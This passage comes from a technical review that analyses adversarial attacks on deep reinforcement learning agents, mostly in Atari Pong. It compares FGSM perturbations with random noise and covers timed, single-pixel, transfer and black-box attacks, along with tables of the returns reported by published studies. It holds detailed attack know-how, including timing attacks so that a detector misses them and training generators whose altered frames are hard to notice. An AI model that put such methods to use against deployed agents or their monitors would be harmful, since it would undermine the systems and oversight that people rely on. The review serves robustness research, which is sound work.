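Three quarters of the noise, measured by mean square, is therefore uniform brightening, and the other quarter varies randomly from pixel to pixel. At β = 0.02, the brightening is 0.01 and the random part has a root-mean-square size of 0.0058. The random part is only 5.8 times as large as the FGSM perturbation of 0.001, or 10 times if the comparison uses the largest pixel change. These ratios apply to noise with a mean of zero, assuming that the brightening didn't cancel out harm from the random part.

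The run at β = 0.05 is also hard to interpret because the noise brightens the whole picture by 0.025, about six grey levels. Pong's background hardly changes during a game, so training would not have taught the agent to ignore such a shift. The shift might have done all the damage. If so, the agent could have tolerated much stronger zero-mean noise, and FGSM's advantage over that noise would be larger than it looks. Running the agent once with a constant 0.025 added to every pixel and once with noise between −0.025 and 0.025 would separate the effect of the brightening from that of the random variation.

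For a linear score with balanced Gaussian weights, the √d argument implies that speckle from Unif(0, β) has the same typical effect as FGSM when β is about 116 times ε. Kos and Song's results are consistent with that ratio, but also with much smaller and larger ones.

Most later studies chose other kinds of noise. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019), for example, used Gaussian noise alongside FGSM on agents trained for Pong and two other tasks. According to *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most earlier work used either normal noise or uniform noise between −ε and ε. That study adds random signs, a one-sided exponential distribution, and noise correlated from one step to the next. At each ε, it reports only the kind that lowered the return most. This baseline is stricter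 because an attack that does more damage than one kind of noise might still do less than another kind.

### Pong agents trained in other ways

Kos and Song tested one game, one training algorithm and one attack. In the concurrent study by Huang and colleagues, agents trained with A3C and TRPO seemed more resistant to attack than those trained with DQN, so Kos and Song may have picked one of the harder targets for FGSM. But a DQN agent might also be more sensitive to noise, so it's unclear how the ratio would change.

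The closest thing to a replication fixes the size of the change and compares the damage. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested Pong agents trained with DQN, A2C and PPO, and played five episodes in each condition:

| Training algorithm | ε | Return without interference | With random noise | With FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
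| DQN | 0.004 | 20.5 | 19.9 | −20.6 |
| A2C | 0.008 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −21.0 |
| PPO | 0.001 | 20.6 | 20.7 | −18.5 |

For DQN and A2C, FGSM lowers the probability of the preferred action, as in Kos and Song's attack. For PPO, the objective is to move the probabilities of all actions as far as possible from their original values, measured by KL divergence.

Noise lowered the DQN agent's score by 0.6 points, which is within the variation between episodes, and did not lower the other two agents' scores. FGSM lowered each agent's score by between 39 and 42 points. The PPO result is especially close to Kos and Song's, because FGSM succeeded in both at a nominal ε of 0.001. The perturbation sizes are not exactly equivalent, since Qiaoben and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the whole change rather than the change to each pixel. If they scaled that limit to ε√d, as Huang and colleagues did,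 then ε is the root-mean-square change per pixel.

On that reading, the strongest noise in the table has a root-mean-square size of 0.008, below the 0.0115 that Kos and Song's agent had already tolerated, so it is unsurprising that the two studies agree. Qiaoben and colleagues show that the direction of a small change matters for three more Pong agents, but they don't narrow down the factor, because the noise never came close to ruining play. Measuring the factor would take repeated runs on the same trained agent, reducing the FGSM perturbation until the attack fails and increasing the noise until it ruins play.

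Ordinary agents are still vulnerable to computed changes. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) reports that a standard DQN agent's Pong score fell from 21.0 to −21.0 under projected gradient descent with ε = 1/255, a single grey level. Agents trained to resist such attacks still scored 21.0.

### Maps of the chosen action

Kos and Song also looked at how the agent's choice changes around a single frame x. They took two perpendicular directions, each of length 1. The first, d₁, follows the FGSM perturbation for that frame, and the second, d₂, is random. They then gave the network the input

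x + u·d₁ + v·d₂

for many values of u and v, and coloured each point (u, v) according to the action the agent chose. Because an A3C agent draws its action at random from its probabilities, they sampled seven actions at each point and plotted the most common one.

Kos and Song found that these maps were fragmented, whereas a flat decision boundary would give two regions separated by a straight line almost at right angles to the FGSM direction. The maps stayed fragmented after they merged the six actions into the three that have distinct effects in Pong (up, down and no movement). Agents retrained on noise or on FGSM perturbations gave maps that looked, if anything, more fragmented.

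Fragmentation casts doubt on the low-curvature assumption behind the theorems. It also means that a larger FGSM step does not necessarily do more damage, because the step can pass through a region where the agent would change its move and land in one where it makes its original move.

The maps are harder to reconcile with the noise experiment. Both axes run from about −0.08 to 0.08, and the FGSM example with ε = 0.001 lies at u = 0.001 × 42 = 0.042, roughly halfway to the edge. The noise with β = 0.02 has a length of about 0.48, six times the distance from the centre to the edge. If a step of less than 0.08 in a random direction can change the action, noise of length 0.48 should change many actions, yet the agent kept playing well.

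This may be partly because many of the changed actions don't affect the score. While the ball is travelling towards the opponent, a Pong agent can move its paddle the wrong way and still have time to correct the mistake. The agent also learned to win while drawing its actions at random, so it must already have coped with occasional unlikely choices.

The sampling may also create some of the fragments. If the policy gives two actions probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent throughout part of the map, the less likely action will win the vote of seven at about 29 per cent of the points there, and the area will look speckled even though the probabilities are constant. With a split of 90 to 10, this happens at only 0.3 per cent of points. A map of the probabilities themselves would show how much of the fragmentation is real, and maps of more frames would show whether this one is typical.

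Later work on Atari agents provides some independent evidence that sensitive directions are common. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, found that the directions to which agents are most sensitive are correlated across games, and suggested that the agents rely on similar fragile features. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) argues that such directions are abundant, because changes designed without access to the policy could do more damage than optimised ones while looking more like the original frame. This is consistent with random noise being harmless in Pong, because a change designed without knowledge of the agent can still be far from random.

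### Choosing the worst of many random changes

An attacker can also search random noise for a harmful perturbation. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) draw several noise samples at every step and check which action the agent would take under each one. They then use the sample whose action has the lowest Q-value in the true state. Because this choice depends on the agent's own value estimates, the result is an adversarial perturbation by the definitions used here and can't serve as a noise baseline.

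The second attack by Pattanaik and colleagues uses a gradient. It computes the direction that most raises the probability of the action with the lowest Q-value, tries several random step lengths in that direction and again keeps the worst outcome. They compared both attacks with FGSM as Huang and colleagues use it, and with a version of gradient descent that takes many steps but doesn't check the results. The agents used double DQN, a variant of DQN that corrects its tendency to overestimate Q-values. Their tasks were cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and mountain car, where it drives an underpowered car up a hill. The gradient attack with checking did the most damage, followed by the sampled noise, and both beat FGSM and the unchecked gradient descent.

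Aiming at the worst action can't fully explain the success of Pattanaik and colleagues' gradient attack on cart-pole, although they credit that aim. The agent can only push left or right, so making the preferred action less likely is the same as making the worst one more likely. For a given network, both losses therefore have gradients in the same direction. The attack's advantage must come from some other difference, most plausibly from testing each candidate before using it.

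The ranking of sampled noise above FGSM also depends on the cart-pole agent having only four inputs. In four dimensions, a random direction has about a 5 per cent chance of lying within 37 degrees of the most harmful one, so 50 draws have a 93 per cent chance of including at least one such direction. With 1,764 pixels, both chances are effectively zero.

Sampling would help far less in Pong. For a linear score, the best of 100 random-sign samples would cut the preferred action's lead by about 2.5 times the typical change from a single sample, and the best of a million would cut it by about 5 times that change. FGSM would cut it by about 34 times that change if the weights are Gaussian.

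Pattanaik and colleagues also tested an agent that used radial basis functions instead of a deep network. These functions estimate Q-values by blending smoothly between fixed reference points. The agent withstood the attacks better than the deep network. They suggest that deep networks fit Q-values with many linear pieces, which makes the estimates change more abruptly. This would be consistent with the fragmented maps from Pong, although Pattanaik and colleagues did not map their own agents' choices.

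In Pong, aiming for the worst action brought no clear benefit. Qiaoben and colleagues tested a worst-action attack based on Pattanaik and colleagues' method. With a single FGSM step, it lowered their DQN agent's return to −19.0, compared with −20.6 for the attack that only pushes the agent away from its preferred action. The worst-action attack's return varied by 2.8 points between episodes, so five games are too few to show which attack is stronger. Against the A2C agent, both attacks lowered the return to −21.0, the lowest possible score.

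## How many frames an attacker must perturb

In the Pong comparisons, the attacker changed every frame. Changing fewer frames would leave fewer altered images for a monitor to detect and take less computation while the game runs. Unlike random noise, an attack can also be timed for the right moment.

### Three schedules in Pong

Kos and Song tried three cheaper schedules on their A3C Pong agent, using FGSM with ε = 0.001 throughout:

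| Schedule | Frames changed per episode | New perturbation computed | Effect on play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | all | every frame | attack succeeded |
| Every tenth frame only | about 125 | every tenth frame | little |
| Every frame, reusing the last perturbation | all | every tenth frame | as strong as the first schedule |
| Frames with an estimated value above 1.4 | about 120 | on those frames | very effective |

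As with their noise experiment, they plot the returns as curves and describe the effects in words.

An attacker who reuses a perturbation for ten frames computes one tenth as many gradients but still has to perturb every frame. Surprisingly, the old perturbation keeps working, even though FGSM pushes against the action that the agent preferred on the first frame and the agent may prefer a different one a few frames later. This is probably because most of a Pong screen stays the same from one frame to the next, so the signs of the gradient mostly stay the same too. Universal perturbations extend this reuse by applying one pattern for the whole game.

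For the last schedule, the attacker ran the agent's value function on the unaltered frame and injected a perturbation only if the estimate was above 1.4. Kos and Song reasoned that a high value means the agent is about to score. A single point in Pong is worth 1, so an estimate of 1.4 must also include later points.

### Why the moment mattered more than the count

The blind and value-guided schedules used almost the same number of injections, so the count can't explain the difference in their results. If injecting every tenth frame comes to 125 injections, an episode lasts about 1,250 frames. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21, so it has between 21 and 41 points. An agent that wins nearly every point plays about 21 points, which gives the blind attacker about six injections per point. The value-guided attacker had between three and six.

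The agent can easily survive six isolated injections per point because it has nine clean frames after each one in which to steer the paddle back. The value lost by a wrong move, V(s) − Q(s, a), is also close to zero on most frames and large on only a few, which a blind attacker rarely hits.

But the two schedules probably also differed in how they spaced the perturbed frames. A value estimate tends to rise and fall over many frames, so the frames above 1.4 would come in runs. The value-guided attacker could then push the paddle the wrong way several times in a row, which the blind attacker never could. These runs may explain Kos and Song's result as much as the choice of moment does. Perturbing runs of about five frames at random moments would separate the two explanations, but they didn't test this.

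The value function is also an indirect guide to when an attack will do the most harm. It should be near its peak when the ball has already passed the opponent's paddle and nothing the agent does can change the outcome. It may be lower when the ball is heading for the agent's own corner, where one wrong move can lose the point. An attacker would do better to estimate directly how much harm a wrong move would do.

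### The preference gap

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, stated the attacker's problem formally. Let sₜ be the input at step t, δₜ a perturbation, and bₜ a switch that is 1 if the attacker uses the perturbation and 0 if not. For an episode of L steps, the attacker chooses all the bₜ and δₜ so as to

minimise the expected return when the agent sees sₜ + bₜδₜ, subject to b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L ≤ Γ,

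where Γ is the largest number of steps the attacker may alter. There are 2^L ways to set the switches, or about 10³⁷⁶ for an episode of 1,250 steps, and each choice changes the states that follow. Lin and colleagues therefore used a rule of thumb, which they call the strategically-timed attack.

The rule relies on how strongly the agent prefers its best action to its worst:

c(s) = max_a π(a | s) − min_a π(a | s).

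The attacker injects a perturbation when c(s) ≥ τ, so a higher threshold τ means fewer injections. For a DQN agent, Lin and colleagues first convert the Q-values to probabilities with a softmax, as Huang and colleagues did. The idea is that a well-trained agent spreads probability evenly across actions when its choice doesn't matter and concentrates it when one action is essential.

They also replaced FGSM with a targeted perturbation that makes the agent take its least preferred action. They found it with the method from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which searches over many gradient steps for the smallest change that produces a chosen output. The search stopped once no pixel differed from the original by more than 0.007, or 1.8 grey levels.

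Lin and colleagues illustrate the rule with two moments from a game of Pong. At step 25 the ball is far from the agent's paddle, and a perturbation has no effect on the score. At step 84 the ball is about to arrive, and the agent would otherwise move up. A perturbation makes it move down, and it misses the ball.

They plot the gap for this game, but made-up probabilities show more clearly how the rule works. Pong has six actions, two for each of the three effects:

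| Step | Stay (two actions) | Up (two actions) | Down (two actions) | c(s) | Attack if τ = 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.18, 0.16 | 0.17, 0.17 | 0.16, 0.16 | 0.02 | no |
| 84 | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.60, 0.33 | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.59 | yes |

At step 84, FGSM would lower the probability of the first "up" action, but the agent might switch to the second "up" action, which would not hurt its play. The targeted perturbation is designed to make the agent choose the action with probability 0.01, which moves the paddle down.

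The same numbers show a weakness of the rule. The agent is 93 per cent certain that it should move up, but the gap is only 0.59 because two actions split that probability. With τ = 0.7, the attacker would miss the most important moment of the rally. The gap can be much smaller for DQN agents. If one action's Q-value is half a point above five equal ones, which is a large difference in Pong, the softmax gives a gap of only 0.10. The attacker therefore has to tune τ separately for each agent.

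### A quarter of the steps

Lin and colleagues tested A3C and DQN agents on Ms Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. They varied τ and plotted the return against the share of steps attacked. On average, attacking 25 per cent of the steps lowered the return as much as attacking all of them, but they show the results for individual games only as curves. The DQN agents were more vulnerable than the A3C agents in most of the games, but not in Pong.

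Lin and colleagues compared their attack with one on every step, but not with one on a random quarter of the steps. A random quarter might have been enough in some games, because the return can't fall below the lowest possible score. Kos and Song's blind schedule is the closest control, but it covers one game, attacks one step in ten and uses a different perturbation.

Returns for individual games are available in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, which reran both timed attacks nine years later alongside FGSM on every frame. These are the results for DQN agents whose weights the attacker knows, averaged over ten runs:

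| Game | No attack | FGSM on every frame | Timed by value (Kos and Song) | Timed by preference gap (Lin and colleagues) | The 2026 temporal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.8 | −20.3 | −18.4 | −17.9 | −21.0 |
| Breakout | 356 | 34 | 31 | 58 | 7 |
| Chopper Command | 3,556 | 401 | 770 | 1,181 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 2,385 | 17 | 89 | 150 | 18 |
| Qbert | 17,891 | 165 | 678 | 543 | 51 |
| Space Invaders | 1,005 | 124 | 170 | 210 | 60 |

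The timed attacks did between 75 and 101 per cent of the damage that FGSM did on every frame. The weakest case was the preference-gap attack in Chopper Command. The same attack was also weak against the A3C agent in Pong, reducing the return to −10.8, compared with −20.4 for FGSM on every frame. The results broadly support Lin and colleagues, but in most of these games timed attacks do somewhat less damage than attacking every frame.

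The paper doesn't report how many frames the timed attacks changed, so its results can't confirm the figure of 25 per cent. Its Qbert results also appear to contain a copying error, because the average returns are identical to the hundredth of a point for attacks with and without access to the weights.

The number of attacked steps also depends on where the attacker alters the input. Lin and colleagues' agents receive the last four frames as a stack, and the attacker can alter the whole stack for one decision and leave it clean for the next. Someone who tampered with the camera image couldn't do this, because each altered frame would stay in the stack for four decisions. A single altered frame could therefore disturb all four, although the attacker would have less control over each.

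### Steering the agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues' second attack, the enchanting attack, steers the agent over many consecutive steps to a state the attacker has chosen. A separate network predicts the screen that a given series of actions will produce. The attacker samples 2,000 series, keeps the 400 predicted to end closest to the target state, samples new ones that resemble them, and repeats. A targeted perturbation then makes the agent take the first action of the best series, and the attacker plans again from the new state.

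When the target was fewer than 40 steps away, this attack reached it more than 70 per cent of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate. Lin and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the final screen was close enough to the target screen, but they don't say how often an undisturbed agent would have ended up equally close. Much of a game screen never changes, so that rate could be well above zero.

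### A few frames and a single pixel

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, reduced the number of frames and the number of pixels together. Their attacker doesn't know the weights and can only submit images and read off the action probabilities, so this is a black-box attack. It looks for a change δ that makes

max over j ≠ o of π(j | s + δ) − π(o | s + δ)

positive, where o is the action that the agent prefers on the clean image. A positive result means that some other action now has the highest probability, so an agent that always plays its favourite action must switch.

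The search uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with ten random candidates, each a list of pixel positions and new brightness values. It keeps the best candidates, combines and alters them, and stops as soon as one succeeds or after 400 queries.

Qu and colleagues chose when to attack using the entropy of the action probabilities, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 (the agent is certain) to 1 (all actions are equally likely). The attacker attacks when this value is below a threshold. In Pong, entropy was low when the ball was near the paddle, a pattern similar to that of Lin and colleagues' preference gap.

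Changing four pixels or fewer, and only in frames with below-average entropy, was enough to ruin most of the agents trained with DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR (a variant of A2C with a different update rule) on six games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, changing a single pixel cut the return of all four agents by more than half. In Qbert, changing two pixels reduced the DQN agent's return from 10,000 to 0.

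The most extreme result also comes from Breakout, where changing one pixel in about six frames, out of an average of 535, lowered the DQN agent's return from 224 to 13.7, a loss of 94 per cent. A Breakout player has five lives and loses one for each missed ball, so six frames is barely more than one per life. The PPO agent lost much of its return after 27 altered frames.

Qu and colleagues' single-pixel attack is sparse, but it isn't a fainter version of attacks that change every pixel. Turning one pixel from black to white changes it by 1, the maximum, whereas Kos and Song's FGSM perturbation changed each pixel by 0.001. The Euclidean length of the one-pixel change is also 1, the same as for an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.006 on a stack of four 84 by 84 frames. Only the sum of the changes is small, at 1 compared with 168 for the ε = 0.006 perturbation.

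Their results also show why the percentage of frames attacked can be misleading. When an attack costs the agent a life or ends the game, the episode gets shorter, so the same number of injections makes up a larger share of its frames. The absolute number is easier to compare, and ideally it is reported together with the return lost.

Entropy worked less well as a guide for the DQN agents, whose returns in Pong and Seaquest hardly fell until the threshold was close to 1. Qu and colleagues suggest that converting Q-values into probabilities leaves few frames below a given threshold. The earlier example is consistent with this, since one Q-value half a point above five equal ones gives an entropy of 0.99. The agent's choice on such a frame may matter a great deal, even though the entropy is close to that of a random choice.

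One of their side experiments supports Kos and Song's finding that an old perturbation keeps working. The search was much faster when the ten starting candidates included the perturbation from the last attacked frame, and sometimes that perturbation worked without further search.

*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports attacks on even fewer steps. Its critical point attack predicts how the game would unfold after different attacks, estimates the damage from each, and is launched at the step where it would do the most damage. It needed two steps in Pong and Breakout and one in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The method also requires someone to define damage for each task.

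A count of altered steps is hard to interpret without knowing how much return the agent lost. Missing a ball in Pong loses one point, so two altered steps can hardly turn a 20-point win into a 20-point loss if the agent plays normally the rest of the time. Two steps is more likely to be the number needed to make the agent miss one ball than to make it lose a whole game. But in a race, one wrong turn at speed could end the run.

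### Learning when to attack

Lin and colleagues' optimisation problem is less hopeless than 2^L suggests, because the attacker doesn't have to fix the whole schedule in advance. Let W(s, k) be the lowest expected return that an attacker can force from state s with k injections left. Without discounting,

W(s, k) = min{ E[r + W(s′, k)], min_a E[r + W(s′, k − 1)] },

where r is the next reward and s′ the next state. The first term covers waiting, with the agent acting on the clean frame. The second covers attacking now, and its inner minimum runs over the actions that a permitted perturbation can cause. With no injections left, W(s, 0) is the agent's ordinary expected return V(s). This is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with the attacker as the learner, so the attacker can train a network to solve it approximately.

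Sun and colleagues' second method, the antagonist attack, is similar. Another agent, the antagonist, looks at each state and outputs a number p and a wrong action for the victim to take. If p is above 0.5, the attacker injects a perturbation aimed at that action. The antagonist learns by trial and error, so nobody has to define damage for the task. On four simulated robot tasks, the attack needed to perturb fewer than five steps.

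Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DQN attacker that chooses only whether to attack. Its reward, which they also use to score attacks, is

½ × (success rate − attack rate) + ½ × (share of the possible return lost),

where the success rate is the proportion of injections that change the agent's action and the attack rate is the proportion of steps attacked. An attacker who changed the action on every step and took all the return would score 0.5, and higher scores require fewer injections.

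They compared the learned timing with the preference-gap rule and with what they call uniform timing, each combined with three ways of computing the perturbation. These are the scores for Pong:

| Perturbation | Uniform timing | Preference gap | Learned timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Carlini and Wagner's method | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

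Across the five games and three perturbations that Li and colleagues tested, their learned timing had the highest score in 12 of 15 comparisons and tied for the highest in two. It lost narrowly to the preference-gap rule in Pong with FGSM, although they write that their method did better in every case.

Li and colleagues describe the uniformly timed attacks as following a uniform distribution, which probably means they came at random moments. The attacks can't have come at every step, even though Li and colleagues credit this timing to Huang and colleagues, because that would limit the score to 0.5. The score of 0.77 implies an attack rate of at most 46 per cent. If the moments were random, this is the control that Lin and colleagues left out, and choosing the moment did help in Pong. It's unclear by how much, because the score combines return lost with injections saved.

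By similar arithmetic, the score of 0.98 implies that the attacker altered at most 5 per cent of the steps and brought the average return to about −19 or lower, even allowing for rounding. This assumes that Li and colleagues scored whole episodes. Elsewhere they report returns of −9.4 with 56 per cent of the steps attacked, −8.7 with 15 per cent and −11.4 with 4 per cent, compared with an average of 17.9 without interference. They don't identify the attacks behind these three results, but the one that altered the smallest share of steps lowered the return the most.

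Good timing didn't make weak perturbations effective, though. Carlini and Wagner's method scored at most 0.15 in Pong with any of the three timings. Li and colleagues note that its perturbations were the smallest of the three methods, and suggest that the attacker couldn't learn a stable strategy from such small changes. Lin and colleagues had used the same method successfully, so the result probably depends on the settings.

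Attackers trained on one game transferred poorly to others. An attacker trained on Seaquest scored 0.04 in Pong, compared with 0.98 for one trained on Pong. Attackers trained on Pong scored between 0.47 and 0.64 in other games, which Li and colleagues count as some ability to transfer. But an attacker could score 0.5 without learning when to attack, by attacking successfully on every step.

The temporal attack of 2026 perturbs every step, aiming to make the perturbations work together rather than to use fewer of them. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, takes the recent states, actions and perturbations and produces the next perturbation. It learns from 40,000 recorded episodes of other attacks, guided towards the most harmful examples by an estimate of how much each perturbation lowered later reward.

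This attack clearly beat FGSM in Breakout, Qbert and Space Invaders, and the two were nearly equal in the other three games. Some of its strength seems to come from using many past steps. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the agent's return under attack was 118 when the longest of the transformer's three time windows covered 20 steps, compared with 630 when the longest covered 8 and 583 when all three covered 5. In a simulated football game, FGSM and the two timed attacks often made the player lose the ball, while the temporal attack tended to make the player pass to an opponent.

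The same paper gives a reason to doubt that fewer injections always keep an attack hidden. One detector caught 69 per cent of the Pong frames altered by the preference-gap attack. If its misses were independent of one another, it would miss two altered frames in a row only about 10 per cent of the time, and 120 in a row practically never. A very short attack would therefore have a better chance of going undetected, but an attack on a quarter of the steps would almost certainly be caught. The paper doesn't give the rate of false alarms, so it's hard to say how useful the detector would be.

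### Noise at the chosen moments

All these timed attacks use computed perturbations. Kos and Song tested random noise only on the schedule that perturbs every frame. Lin and colleagues, Qu and colleagues, and Li and colleagues didn't test noise at the moments their rules select. The 2026 paper uses random perturbations only to collect training data. So when an attack on a few frames ruins an agent's play, we can't tell from these experiments how much of the damage depends on computing the perturbation and how much any disturbance at the same moments would have caused.

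Separating the effect of timing from the effect of perturbation type requires four conditions with the same number of injections: FGSM at chosen moments, FGSM at random moments, noise at chosen moments and noise at random moments. The random moments should come in runs of the same length as the chosen ones, to avoid the ambiguity in Kos and Song's result.

Noise would probably change almost no actions under the preference-gap rule, which selects frames where the agent's preferred action has a large lead. FGSM can overturn such a lead, but noise rarely can. For example, if the lead is ten times the shift that random-sign noise typically causes, noise overturns it with a probability of about 10⁻²³ in the linear approximation. Noise applied at random moments would change more actions, though mostly unimportant ones.

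If so, good timing would multiply the damage from a computed perturbation and reduce the damage from noise. An experimenter who tested noise only at the chosen moments would find a huge advantage for FGSM, partly because the timing rule had selected the frames where noise is least effective.

Noise could do better under Kos and Song's value rule, because a high value doesn't imply that one action scores far above the others. They could have tested this directly by adding noise only to the 120 or so frames with a value above 1.4. They already had noise at β = 0.05 that severely damaged play when it was on every frame. If play had still collapsed, an attacker with good timing could succeed without computing a perturbation, although the noise would have to be much larger than FGSM's 0.001.

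## Perturbations made with less knowledge of the agent or the frame

White-box FGSM uses the target network's weights and the exact frames the network is about to receive, while random noise uses neither. Other attacks use only some of this information, so comparing them shows which kind of knowledge the damage depends on.

| Attack | Target's weights | Current frame | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
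| White-box FGSM | yes | yes | none |
| Transfer | no | yes | weights of another network trained on the same game |
| Attack learned by trial | no | yes | the agent's actions and rewards in many practice games |
| Universal perturbation | yes, before the game | no | frames from an earlier episode |
| Random noise | no | no | none |

### Full knowledge on four games

Huang and colleagues attacked agents trained with DQN, A3C and TRPO on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game and algorithm, they trained five networks from different random starting weights and kept up to three that came within 80 per cent of the maximum score late in training.

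In many cases, FGSM with ε = 0.001 on each pixel at least halved the return. The DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. All the networks had the same architecture, so that can't explain the difference, but the algorithms differ in how the agent acts as well as in how it learns. Suppose a perturbation shifts an agent's preference between the right action and a wrong one from 60–40 to 40–60. A DQN agent, which always takes the action it prefers, goes from always right to always wrong, while an agent that draws its action from those probabilities goes from being right 60 per cent of the time to 40 per cent. The amount of training may also have differed, since Huang and colleagues trained the A3C and TRPO agents for 200 million steps each but say only that the DQN training lasted two days.

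For the same ε, perturbations with an ℓ1 bound did the most damage, roughly as the linear approximation predicts. If the gradient's entries follow a normal distribution, concentrating the whole allowed change on the few dozen most sensitive pixels raises the loss about four times as much as changing every pixel by ε. The advantage is larger if the gradient is concentrated on a few objects, as it may well be in a game with a small ball.

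Huang and colleagues report no noise baseline, so we can't tell from their experiments alone how much of the damage came from the direction of the change. Kos and Song's experiments provide the missing baseline for the ℓ∞ attack on Pong, since their agent tolerated noise up to 20 times as large as 0.001. The ℓ1 attack is harder to judge because its natural baseline, turning about 28 randomly chosen pixels black or white, might itself disturb an agent that is looking for a ball a few pixels wide.

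### Gradients from another network

Someone who can't read an agent's weights can train a substitute network on the same game, compute FGSM perturbations on the substitute and add them to the target's frames. Huang and colleagues tried this in two ways. In transfer across policies, the substitute came from the same training algorithm with different random starting weights. In transfer across algorithms, it came from a different algorithm. They tested every pairing of the networks they had kept. (Some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, had only one good enough network, which left no other to transfer from.)

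White-box attacks did the most damage, transfer across policies did less, and transfer across algorithms did the least. Transfer across algorithms still lowered the return significantly in most of the four games, particularly at larger ε. The size of the loss varied with the game and the algorithm, and Huang and colleagues show it as curves rather than numbers. The finding is limited because the substitute always shared the target's architecture, even when the attacker supposedly knew nothing about how the target had been trained.

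A short calculation shows why a poor substitute can still beat noise. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss and h the gradient computed on the substitute. The attacker adds ε·sign(h). Let p be the share of ‖g‖₁ that falls on pixels where g and h have the same sign. Those pixels raise the target's loss and the others lower it, so to a linear approximation the loss rises by

pε‖g‖₁ − (1 − p)ε‖g‖₁ = (2p − 1)ε‖g‖₁.

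A white-box attacker has p = 1. Random signs give p close to ½, and what remains is the small chance imbalance that makes noise shift the loss at all. For four stacked frames and Gaussian gradients, a white-box perturbation moves the loss 134 times as far as random signs typically do, which gives:

| Agreement p | Share of the white-box effect | Multiple of the typical effect of random signs |
|---|---|---|
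| 0.51 | 2% | 2.7 |
| 0.55 | 10% | 13 |
| 0.60 | 20% | 27 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 67 |
| 1 | 100% | 134 |

If a substitute matches the sign of the target's gradient at 55 per cent of pixels, where chance would give 50 per cent, its perturbation has 13 times the effect of noise but only a tenth of the effect of a white-box perturbation. The attacker therefore needs a larger ε, which is consistent with the observation that transfer worked best at larger ε.

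*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* also found that attacks did less damage without access to the target's weights. It gives two reasons: the substitute's gradients don't match how the target makes decisions, and the perturbations fit the substitute too closely. Both lower p in the calculation above.

The ℓ1 attack lost much less in transfer. For most games and algorithms, it was nearly as strong against agents trained with a different algorithm as it was with full access. This may be because it can draw recognizable objects, as one of these attacks did when it added a false ball in Pong. Every network that plays Pong well has to respond to something that looks like a ball, whatever its weights, while a faint speckle over the whole screen depends on the signs of thousands of separate gradient entries.

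### A black-box attack that barely beat noise

*Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* provides the clearest evidence against transferred perturbations, which often did only slightly more damage than Gaussian noise in its experiments. Its attacker knows less than Huang and colleagues' does. It can only watch the target play, cannot train in the game, and does not know the target's architecture or algorithm. It uses recordings of the target's play to train a network that predicts the target's next action from recent frames and actions, then computes perturbations on that network. The network predicted the actions of DQN agents correctly 97 per cent of the time in Pong and 86 per cent in Space Invaders.

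The perturbations made the agents take unwanted actions more often than noise did, but noise lowered the agents' scores by about as much. This could happen if the extra unwanted actions barely lowered the score, or if the perturbations and the noise had both already pushed it close to its minimum.

There are also good reasons to expect a low p here. The predicting network receives the agent's past actions as input. If the agent often repeats its last move, the network can predict it accurately while using little information from the screen, and the network's gradient with respect to the pixels may then reveal little about the target. The attacker was also limited to altering the newest frame, because the paper assumes that frames already in the agent's memory can't be changed.

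The paper also argues that earlier attacks on such agents were only marginally better than noise. The Pong experiments by Qiaoben and colleagues show that this does not hold in general for white-box attacks. But the paper's recommendation to use random noise as the baseline for any attack on an agent is sound. It matters most for weak black-box attacks, where the advantage over noise may be small or absent.

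Unlike noise, the imitating network did let the attacker perturb the current frame in a way that had a high probability of changing the agent's action after a chosen delay.

### Learning from the agent's rewards

An attacker without the agent's weights can also learn by trial and error. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a generator network takes each frame and outputs a perturbation. A second network estimates how much reward the agent will collect under attack, and the generator trains to lower that estimate. A third learns to distinguish altered frames from clean ones, which pushes the generator towards changes that are hard to notice. Part of the training takes place in a learned simulator of the game. Against Atari agents, training took 80,000 steps in the real game and 400,000 queries to the agent, after which the attacker needs no more queries.

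The Atari agents were trained with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and every attack used ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. Two of the comparison attacks in the table, MAD and PA-AD, have access to the agent's weights. MAD changes the action probabilities as much as possible on each frame. PA-AD learns from rewards which way to push the policy, then uses the gradient to push it that way. OPTIMAL, like SEBA, learns from rewards without access to the weights.

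| Game | No attack | MAD (white-box) | PA-AD (white-box) | OPTIMAL (black-box) | SEBA (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 34 | 21 | 6 | 32 | 10 |
| Pong | 21 | 15 | −21 | 18 | 3 |
| Alien | 8,858 | 3,364 | 443 | 7,400 | 982 |

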